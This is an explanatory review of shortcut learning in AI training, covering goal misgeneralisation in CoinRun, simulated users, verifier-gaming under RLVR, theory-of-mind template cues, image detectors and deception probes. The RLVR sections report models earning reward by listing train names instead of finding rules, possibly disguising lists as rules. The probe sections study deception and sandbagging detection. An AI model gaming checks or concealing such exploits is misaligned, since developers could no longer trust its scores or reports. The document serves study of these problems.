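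The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also used a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same levels.

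The success rate alone can misleadingly suggest that an agent has partly learned to look for coins. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at staying alive.

Training on CoinRun levels with the coin elsewhere would discourage the shortcut, because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward. In the search experiment, by contrast, an agent may lose nothing by searching needlessly.

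### Generated websites and databases

Developers now train language-model agents in generated websites and databases, which have many more regularities than a platform game. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) examined 500 websites and 6,842 tasks on them. A language model had written the websites, which had an average of 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, placeholder text, missing buttons or details that contradicted those on other pages. Agents could complete only 48.6% of the tasks.

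The method first records the site's pages, links, database and tasks in a structured form. Programs and language models then find and repair defects until as many tasks as possible have at least one working solution. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better on three established web benchmarks.

An impossible task mostly wastes training, since the agent fails whatever it does, but repairing the task doesn't remove spurious cues. If a generator always lists the cheapest product first, an agent could complete every "buy the cheapest" task by clicking on the top product, and the final order would still pass a check. The three benchmarks provide some evidence against such site-specific habits, but they are also fixed test environments and don't measure the gap between generated and live websites.

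Features meant to make an environment useful can also give agents cues. *LOGIGEN* starts its databases close to the limits set by their rules, so that the agent has to deal with those rules immediately. For example, a course with room for 30 students would start with 29 enrolled. An agent could learn to assume that courses are almost full instead of checking.

*LOGIGEN*'s tool replies are also unusually informative. If an action breaks a rule, the reply identifies the rule and includes a hint about what to do, while ordinary software might return only an obscure error message. An agent could learn to rely on these hints. The penalty for breaking rules should discourage it from trying forbidden actions just to get a hint, but it may still be unable to recover when it makes a mistake and gets a less useful reply. A developer could test for this by keeping the tasks and tools the same and replacing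 the replies with terse ones.

### Simulated users

Many agents have to talk to customers or other users, and developers often have a language model play the user. The agent can then learn to depend on how this model behaves.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings and retail orders. Every conversation used GPT-5.2 as the agent and the same program to check the final database. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users.

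The simulated users tended to supply all the details at once, while people more often left the agent to ask for them. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's. An agent trained only with such users would get little practice in asking for a missing order number or dealing with an angry customer. The people in the study were also playing assigned roles, so the gap between simulated users and real customers could be different.

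Four of the simulated users, all models fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour, produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate without behaving like a person.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. With GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

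Seshadri and colleagues also had people do 18 tasks, spanning six levels of difficulty, with the agent. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded with 39.0% of these participants. They conclude that simulation underestimates agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

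Part of this pattern may come from how the study chose its tasks. It measured difficulty with only five simulated runs per task and used those same rates in the comparison. A task on which the agent succeeds 15% of the time would produce five failures in a row 44% of the time, so success on the "hardest" tasks would probably rise even if the same simulated user were run again. This problem doesn't affect the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single simulated user would hide that difference.

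Both studies tested existing agents. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, studied how training with simulated users affects assistants. They started each assistant from the same small language model and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a model told to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from real chatbot conversations.

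Two language models scored each conversation, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, from 68.5 to 88.5. Its score with the fine-tuned user, which wasn't used in training, rose by only 12 points. In a study of 283 people doing writing tasks, participants preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance.

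The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the original assistant in 58.1% of the human comparisons. It also scored 88.7 with the role-playing user, slightly more than the assistant that had trained with that user. This is good evidence that the simulator mattered, because the starting model, training method and reward judges were the same. The comparison doesn't identify the cue that the first assistant used. Suh and colleagues suggest that it had adapted to a narrow range of predictable replies, but some of its gains may have come from learning what the judges scored highly.

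*LOGIGEN* provides related evidence from customer-service tasks, where it varied the simulated user's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. Agents trained with a low-temperature user earned more reward during training than those trained with a more varied user, but did worse on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

In the main results, the larger *LOGIGEN* agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, up from 40.7% before training. But DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the user in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from habits that work especially well with that model and less well with other users.

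What agents learn from simulated users can transfer to people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, describes UserRL, a 2025 system in which an open model trained with simulated users outperformed proprietary models. Tests with real people confirmed the result. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with the much more general GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for all nine users in the test, which were not used in training but were also simulators.

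### Varying what shouldn't matter

Robotics researchers have long faced a similar problem, because a robot trained in a simulator may fail in the real world. One remedy is *domain randomisation*, varying properties of the simulator that shouldn't affect the right action. For example, a developer might change the colours, lighting and friction in every training episode. These properties then don't reliably predict the right action, and the real world may look like another variation of the simulator.

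In CoinRun, the property to vary is the coin's position. Let ε be the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and b the chance that an agent that always goes right picks up such a coin on the way. If the agent never dies or gets stuck, going right loses the reward in a share

ε(1 − b)

of the levels. With ε = 0.02 and b at roughly the 55.5% found in the replication, this is 0.9%. Such a small loss might seem too weak to change what the agent learns, but Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. A coin is easy to see, which may explain why so few exceptions were enough.

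The variation doesn't always have to cover every possibility. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect coins throughout it. But Langosco and colleagues needed much more variation in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

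Domain randomisation works only on properties that the developer thinks to vary. CoinRun's obstacles already varied endlessly, but the coin was still always at the right-hand end of the level. In the search experiment, more varied questions wouldn't have helped either if every tagged question had remained factual.

Simulated users have the same problem. Suh and colleagues gave their role-playing user different personalities, such as that of an impatient person who wants short answers, and started conversations with real opening messages. On a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, with other language models comparing the answers, the assistant trained this way beat the original 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the one trained with the basic role-playing user and 68.4% for the one trained with the fine-tuned user. The personalities helped, but the simulated users probably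 still shared habits that the instructions didn't change. Using several language models as users could leave the same habits in place, since Zhou and colleagues found excessive cooperation across model families.

A developer also can't treat all of a user's behaviour as irrelevant, because the agent should respond differently if a customer is impatient or leaves out information. The simulator therefore has to show how these behaviours occur together and change during a conversation. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found. Some behaviours became more human, but the simulator's overall similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

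Fine-tuning a simulated user on human conversations makes the synthetic distribution more like the real one, not just broader. The simulated user can still copy peculiarities of the conversations it was trained on. Suh and colleagues used conversations between people and two older OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. To check for this problem, they built a second simulated user from conversations with different assistants in a different period. The assistant trained with the first simulated user scored 82.8 when tested with the second, compared with 76.8 for the best assistant trained with a role-playing user.

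## Puzzle training with automatic checkers

A model trained on generated puzzles by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can earn full reward without solving them as intended. The checker may accept something that isn't a solution, or a cue in the puzzles may reveal the right answer. Developers need to know which of these the model has exploited, because a stricter checker won't remove a cue from the puzzles.

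### A list that passes as a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a faulty checker. They used SLR-Bench, a generated benchmark whose 1,000 puzzles describe trains and their cars. Each puzzle says which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a minimal logical rule that explains the directions. Here is a version with two trains:

- train0 has one car, car0, which is red. It goes east.
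- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue. It goes west.

A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks that the answer classifies every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. But "train0 goes east" also passes, although the prompt asks for the pattern behind the directions. That answer contains no general rule, so it can't predict which way a third train goes.

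Helff and colleagues detect such answers with *isomorphic perturbation testing*. A program renames all the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other attributes, then checks the model's original answer against the renamed puzzle. If train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, the red-car rule still sends t1 east. The list mentions only train0, which no longer exists, so it fails. Write V(H, T) = 1 if answer H passes on puzzle T, and Φ(T) for the renamed puzzle. An answer counts as a *reward shortcut* if

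V(H, T) = 1 and V(H, Φ(T)) = 0.

The test needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose parameters and reasoning are private. But it catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still pass both checks without finding the intended rule, by describing each eastbound train by its attributes and joining the descriptions with "or". Testing the answer on new trains would catch many such cases.

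### Which models listed names

The puzzles have 20 levels of difficulty. According to *ReaComp* (2026), a rule can combine up to four conditions from a pool that grows with the level. If the pool has L conditions, the number of possible combinations is

C(L, 1) + C(L, 2) + C(L, 3) + C(L, 4),

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. A pool of 100 would give about 4.1 million candidates. At 50 milliseconds per check, the fastest time that *ReaComp* gives, trying them all would take 57 hours. Listing the eastbound trains takes no search at all.

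The table shows results for the 250 puzzles at levels 16 to 20. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the score the original verifier would have given.

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only the original check | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
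| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |

With the original verifier, GPT-5 nano would have beaten GPT-5 by a wide margin, though it found hardly any rules.

Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 reward shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of these, but the combined count for the other models also rose, from 4 to 128 in the detailed results.

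Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. It also found more real rules at higher effort. Shortcuts may have increased because a model with more time can check its rule against the trains and fall back on a list if the rule fails. At high effort, GPT-5 mini ended with a list on about 42% of the hardest puzzles for which it found no real rule.

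Some lists looked like rules. In one case, GPT-5 answered that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. Each car belongs to a single train, so the answer is still a list of trains, identified by their cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also push models to conceal the exploit. But the prompt asked for a rule, so a model might phrase a list as one simply to comply.

None of the eight models classed as trained without RLVR produced a reward shortcut. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. The classification is an assumption for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish enough detail about its training methods. RLVR doesn't always lead to listing. The 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3 were trained with it and produced no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had a longer RLVR stage, produced 13.

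All these results come from one benchmark, and the OpenAI models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may behave differently, and puzzles whose answers can't be written as a list may not have this problem.

### Changing only the verifier

The comparison between models can't show that the verifier caused the listing, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. One earned reward from the original verifier and the other from a verifier that used renamed puzzles.

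For the first copy, the rewards under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The original reward then kept rising while the renamed one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The second copy showed almost no gap throughout. This is strong evidence that training with a faulty verifier can make a model list names, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's models learned the habit from a similar verifier.

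A faulty verifier sometimes does little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One group earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. After 400 steps, the main model's two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, even though almost half of the programs that the original tests wrongly accepted had real bugs. The rest failed the larger set for other reasons. Wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common during training, and models without this training already wrote the same kinds of wrong code.

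The two experiments' results probably differ because listing names works on every train puzzle, whereas the mistakes that weak program tests accept are specific to one task. In the largest category of error that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no general trick to learn. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might have found a trick.

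Developers can look for general tricks before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates deliberately wrong answers and compares a checker's decisions with those of a stricter one. A mathematics checker that accepted the first number in a response passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and stricter comparison of numbers removed the remaining errors. Ray built the faulty checkers on purpose and trained no language model, so these figures don't indicate how common such faults are.

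### Stories about who believes what

A flawless checker can't prevent a model from using a cue in the data. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on stories about what characters believe. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out other people's intentions, feelings and beliefs, including false beliefs.

One of their datasets was Hi-ToM, which He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, generated from templates. One of its stories goes roughly like this, leaving out distractions and some false claims at the end:

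1. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop. A pear is in the red chest.
2. Emma moves the pear to the blue suitcase and leaves.
3. Charlotte leaves, and then Benjamin does.
4. Aiden moves the pear to the blue crate and leaves.
5. Isabella moves the pear back to the red chest and leaves.

A first-order question asks where Aiden thinks the pear is. The answer is the crate, where he last saw it. A second-order question asks where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks it is, and a fourth-order question nests four people's beliefs.

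Sarangi and Salam trained separate copies of the model on different orders, using 900 examples each time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training questions | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to reason | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First- to third-order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| First-order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
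| Fourth-order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

The copy trained on the first three orders did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen. Sarangi and Salam argue that a model with a real theory of mind should find these the hardest, so this one must have exploited some regularity in the templates, though they didn't identify which.

### Why deeper questions can be easier

The templates may explain the inverted curve. Suppose everyone enters together, leaves one at a time and says nothing afterwards. Someone who has left doesn't know about later moves, but those who remain know what that person last saw. The answer to a nested question is then the object's location when the first of the people named in the question left.

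A fourth-order question names four of the five people. If the names are chosen at random, the first person to leave is among them 80% of the time. In the pear story, the answer to every third- and fourth-order question is the blue suitcase.

A model could therefore ignore the names and always answer with where the object was when the first person left. This would be right for at least 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of first-, second-, third- and fourth-order questions, respectively. It would also be right whenever the object hadn't moved between the first departure and the relevant one. If each later person had a 50% chance of moving the object, always to a new place, the expected scores would be 39%, 61%, 78% and 90%. The copy trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 53%, 73% and 86%.

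The match is close enough to make this rule a serious candidate. But the calculation ignores stories with several rounds or false claims, and another rule could produce similar scores. A direct test would use fourth-order questions that omit the first person to leave, in stories where the second person moved the object.

The copy trained on three orders must have learned more than this rule, because it scored 73.3% on first-order questions, far above what the rule would give. Its higher scores on deeper questions are also only limited evidence of a shortcut. A model that reasoned correctly but sometimes lost track of later events would show the same pattern, because the answers to deeper questions usually depend on earlier events.

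Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a similar inversion after training on Hi-ToM and proposed a different rule. The rule answers with the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question left (Isabella, in "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks the pear is?"). They report that it answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

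Their finding shows that a solver can ignore most of the nested beliefs and still do very well, but it doesn't fit Sarangi and Salam's fourth-order run. A model that had learned the outermost-person rule should have answered first-order questions well, since they name only one person, yet accuracy on them fell to 35%. The 99% figure would also be surprising if the names were in random order, because the outermost of four people would leave first only a quarter of the time. Either the order isn't random or the object often stays where it is between the relevant departures.

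He and colleagues had tried to prevent simpler cues. Correct answers appeared in the four quarters of the stories 28.7%, 27.2%, 18.8% and 25.3% of the time, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing a container from the end of the story. But answers that are spread evenly over the whole dataset can still be spread unevenly within each order of question.

### What carried over to other stories

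Sarangi and Salam also tested their models on OpenToM, a set of stories that they hadn't used for training. Accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 61.8% depending on the training data, no clear gain over the 59.2% that the untrained model scored when prompted to reason.

A third dataset, FANToM, consists of conversations that characters join and leave. Models trained on its two-choice questions scored over 90% on new ones. But they did only about as well as the untrained model when they had to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question about the same conversations. Listing is harder because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Still, a model that judged each of five characters independently with 90% accuracy would get 59% of the lists right. The model trained only on FANToM got 41% right.

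The two-choice gain may also be less impressive than it looks. The untrained model scored at most 27% on these questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It seems to have systematically picked the wrong answer, so much of the improvement could have come from reversing that bias.

Zhong and colleagues checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They had a language model propose simple rules for answering the questions, then tested those rules automatically. A rule counted as a plausible shortcut if it beat both chance and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for correlations between answers and surface features such as length. Four of the eight datasets failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

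Training on the other four gave better results. On OpenToM, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 46.4% to 89.1% with RLVR and written reasoning, compared with 83.1% for supervised training. Zhong and colleagues also report that RLVR transferred better to unfamiliar stories and higher-order questions, so small models don't always fail to transfer. Passing the audit doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts, though, because the language model may miss a complicated one. This makes the transfer tests more informative than the 89.1% score.

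The evidence also conflicts on one of the datasets that failed, ExploreToM, whose generator searches for stories that are difficult for existing models. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on its stories, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. But when Sclar, Yu and colleagues, who built the generator, trained Llama-3.1 8B on 79,700 of its examples in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024), accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 30% to 59%. Accuracy on ToMi, another set of template stories, rose from 68% to 95%.

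The base models and training data differed, and the mix of questions may matter. Sclar and colleagues generated random stories and found that in at least 78% of them, every character had the same relevant beliefs, so a model could answer every question about those stories by tracking the objects. Training on more stories in which beliefs differed improved accuracy on ToMi. Hi-ToM can't settle the disagreement, because a model can score well on it without following the nested beliefs.

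None of these training experiments used a model larger than eight billion parameters. The 2026 paper *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* examined reasoning models already trained by RLVR. It suggests that they answer more consistently than their base models when the tasks change, though they may not have learned new ways to reason. This is some reason to doubt that RLVR generally makes social reasoning brittle, but the paper doesn't test what a larger model would learn from Hi-ToM.

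### From logic puzzles to mathematics

Some puzzle training does appear to improve other skills. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver isn't a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. But "Oliver is a knight" and "Zoey is a knave" would then both be false, which makes Oliver's statement true, and a knave can't say anything true. Zoey must therefore be a knave and Oliver a knight.

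Xie and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 such puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which weren't in the training data, rose from 1% to 67%. An eight-person puzzle has 2⁸ = 256 possible answers and only one is right, so a crude cue is less useful here than in SimpleLogic, where always answering "true" could be right most of the time.

The checker required the model to write its reasoning before its answer. In early versions, the model sometimes earned reward by writing a phrase like "thinking process here" instead, or by guessing repeatedly. The researchers tightened the format rules until these tricks stopped earning reward.

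They also changed one character's statement or reordered the statements in training puzzles. Their memorisation score is

accuracy on the original puzzles × (1 − share of those solved that the model still solves after the change).

If a model solves 90% of the original puzzles and still solves 80% of those after they are changed, it scores 0.18. The score rose little or fell during reinforcement learning, but rose quickly during fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. This is good evidence against memorisation during reinforcement learning, but a changed puzzle can keep the cue that a shortcut relies on.

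More surprisingly, accuracy rose by 125% on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so an increase from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. Even so, a shortcut specific to knights-and-knaves puzzles can't explain the improvement, because its cues would be useless in these competitions.

Another possible explanation is that some of the competition problems, which dated from 2021 to 2024, were in the base model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with rewards that didn't reflect correctness. The model's scores still rose sharply on two benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, but hardly changed on LiveMathBench.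 Llama and OLMo models showed no such memorisation effect.

Training may also have taught the model to write longer responses, regardless of what the puzzles contained. Its responses grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Xie and colleagues found that longer responses didn't always bring better results, but the added length may still have helped here.

A gain over the base model could come from better reasoning, recall, or a general effect of training. A convincing control would be to train the same model on the same puzzles with random rewards, then test both trained versions on competition problems written after the base model's release. Repeating this with a model from another family would strengthen the result.

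Later studies disagree about how far puzzle training carries over. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports gains on mathematics after training on several puzzle games, but its seven benchmarks include 2024 AIME problems and other public collections, so contamination is again a concern. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models to schedule activities and to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Scores improved, but often because the models relied more on superficial heuristics.

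### A good method that doesn't last

A model can also learn the intended method and then abandon it when the problems get harder. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for several inputs that would produce it. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 32 could come from 32, 37, 82 or 87. A model can find these inputs by working backwards digit by digit, or by trying numbers until one works.

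The verifier ran the function on each proposed input. To discourage models from submitting many guesses, it gave a score of

number of different correct answers, up to k / max(k, m),

where k is the number of answers requested and m the number submitted. Two correct answers among four guesses would earn only half the credit if k was 2.

After RLVR, the model solved about 90% of new problems at the training difficulty and worked backwards in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried combinations until it ran out of space. On the hardest set, where inputs and outputs had different lengths, accuracy fell to 6%. Another language model classified the methods, so exactly how often the model used each one is uncertain.

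The model had earned its reward by using the intended method, so the drop in accuracy does not seem to be shortcut learning, though the two accuracy figures alone would suggest it. Pang and Wang conclude that neither a weak base model nor a faulty reward explains the drop. They then changed the training set so that half the problems had only one possible answer. These problems were less like the harder test problems, which required several answers, but they gave the model more practice in working backwards. The model used that method almost twice as often on the harder sets, and its accuracy rose substantially.

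## Detectors trained on generated examples

No simple program can check whether a photograph is real or whether a language model is deceiving its user, so developers train detectors for such properties. They usually have to produce the training examples themselves, and the detector can then learn to recognise signs of how the examples were produced instead of the intended property.

### Telling generated images from photographs

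The usual method is to collect photographs, generate some images and train a classifier to separate the two groups. Image generators leave traces that can harm an ordinary classifier but are useful to a detector. However, these traces vary between generators, and the two groups may also differ for unrelated reasons. Suppose every photograph is a compressed JPEG and every generated image is uncompressed. A detector could pass an in-distribution test by detecting compression, then classify any generated image saved as a JPEG as a photograph.

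Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, compared two types of detector. One applies a single linear rule to the 1,024 numbers with which CLIP represents an image, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. The other is a convolutional network whose own parameters change during training, so it can learn to pick up fine traces in the pixels. They used three datasets:

- *CNNSpot* contains older images. Its training part has 1,000 real images and 1,000 from ProGAN, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network. Its test part covers many other older generators, mostly GANs.
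- *SynthBuster+* pairs photographs, mostly of outdoor scenes, with images from 13 generators.
- *SynthCLIC* has 1,633 training photographs and 6,532 counterparts from four newer generators, including Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. The generators worked from captions of the photographs, so the subject of a picture says little about its origin.

The scores below are average precision. Each generated image is assigned the share of generated images among all images ranked at least as high as it, and the score is the average of these shares. With equal numbers of real and generated images, a random ranking scores about 0.5 and the worst possible ranking about 0.31.

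| Detector | Training data | SynthCLIC | CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| CLIP | CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| CLIP | All three sets | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Pixel network | SynthCLIC | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Pixel network | CNNSpot | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pixel network | All three sets | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Willi and colleagues used 168 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail", to investigate what the CLIP detectors might be relying on. CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so they could measure where each image fell between the two descriptions and correlate this with the detector's score. They did this separately for real and generated images so that the label alone couldn't produce the correlation.

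The SynthCLIC detector gave higher "generated" scores to images with clean framing and clean low-light areas. It gave lower scores to images with the texture of instant film, a documentary look or legible text. No single property dominated. The CNNSpot detector's scores correlated more with signs of processing and compression. These correlations don't prove that either detector used any particular property.

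### A ranking that comes out backwards

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks examples. If s is the detector's score,

AUROC = Pr[s(generated) > s(real)] + ½ Pr[s(generated) = s(real)],

for one randomly chosen generated image and one randomly chosen real one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

The SynthCLIC detector had an AUROC of 0.094 on CNNSpot images. Given one real and one generated image, it rated the real one as more likely to be generated about nine times out of ten. A detector that failed to recognise unfamiliar traces would have an AUROC near 0.5, because its scores would be unrelated to the label. An AUROC near zero means that the scores are closely related to the label, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.906, but a developer would need labelled images from the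 new source to know that, and the reversed detector would fail on the newer generators.

This is probably because the detector learned to treat a polished appearance as a sign of generation. Older generated images are often small and visibly flawed, so they look less polished than real photographs. The detector's scores on CNNSpot still correlated with the 168 properties in a fairly similar pattern, which suggests that it applied much the same rule to images where polish was instead a sign of a real photograph.

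The reversal varied by generator. The detector's average precision ranged from 0.33 for ProGAN, almost the lowest possible value, to 0.74 for a generator called CRN. It was also 0.33 or 0.34 for several early diffusion models, so the problem isn't confined to GANs. Willi and colleagues don't specify which CNNSpot images the 0.094 figure covers.

The type of generator may not be the main cause. Images from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, appear in both CNNSpot and SynthBuster+. The CLIP detector trained on ProGAN images scored at least 0.98 on the GLIDE images in CNNSpot but only 0.70 on those in SynthBuster+. Since the generator has the same name in both, the difference probably comes from the real photographs, the prompts and settings, or how the files were processed.

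A CLIP detector trained on all three sets did fairly well on each. CLIP's representation therefore contained enough information for one linear rule to work on both old and new images, but a detector trained on SynthCLIC alone didn't learn that rule. Training on a much wider variety of images also worked. An existing detector trained on 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators and an equal number of real images scored 0.87 on SynthCLIC and 0.97 on CNNSpot.

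### Probes and the instruction to lie

A false statement from a language model may be a mistake rather than a lie, so the text alone often can't reveal deception. Researchers therefore train probes on the model's activations. For each response, they record a list of d numbers, h, from one layer, either at one token or averaged over several. A *linear probe* computes

s = w · h + b,

and converts s into a probability of deception, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the probabilities fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. In a model with 8,192 numbers per layer, a probe can normally fit any labelling of a few thousand examples perfectly. Many different directions w therefore fit the training data, and some of them may have nothing to do with deception.

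Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple roleplaying scenarios. They tested whether the probes could detect Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (*sandbagging*). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

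Giving a model contrasting instructions is a convenient way to get labelled examples, but the instructions are an obvious cue. If the prompt for every deceptive example includes an instruction to lie, and the prompt for every honest one doesn't, a detector can classify all the examples correctly by checking only whether the model was told to lie.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer anyway. The probe could not tell these examples from actual lies. For the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC against honest examples was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it hadn't. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the values were 1.000 and 0.998.

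This is strong evidence that the probe detected the prompt's effect on the model rather than a false answer. Kumar points out that it might still have detected an intention to deceive, since a model could try to lie and fail. Detecting that intention would be useful for monitoring a model, but a probe isn't needed to find an explicit instruction in the prompt.

Changing the subject of the questions doesn't remove cues in the surface structure of the prompts. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and lies about one subject (geography, science or history, with 12 facts each) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.0 every time. According to the paper, the probe may have learned the prompts' surface structure, which was the same in all three subjects.

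### When nobody tells the model to lie

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it did.

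Luikham trained probes either on the last token of the prompt or on the tokens of the response. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on honest responses and the accuracy on deceptive responses.

| Training examples | Test examples | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 98.0% | 0.999 |
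| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 89.3% | 0.918 |
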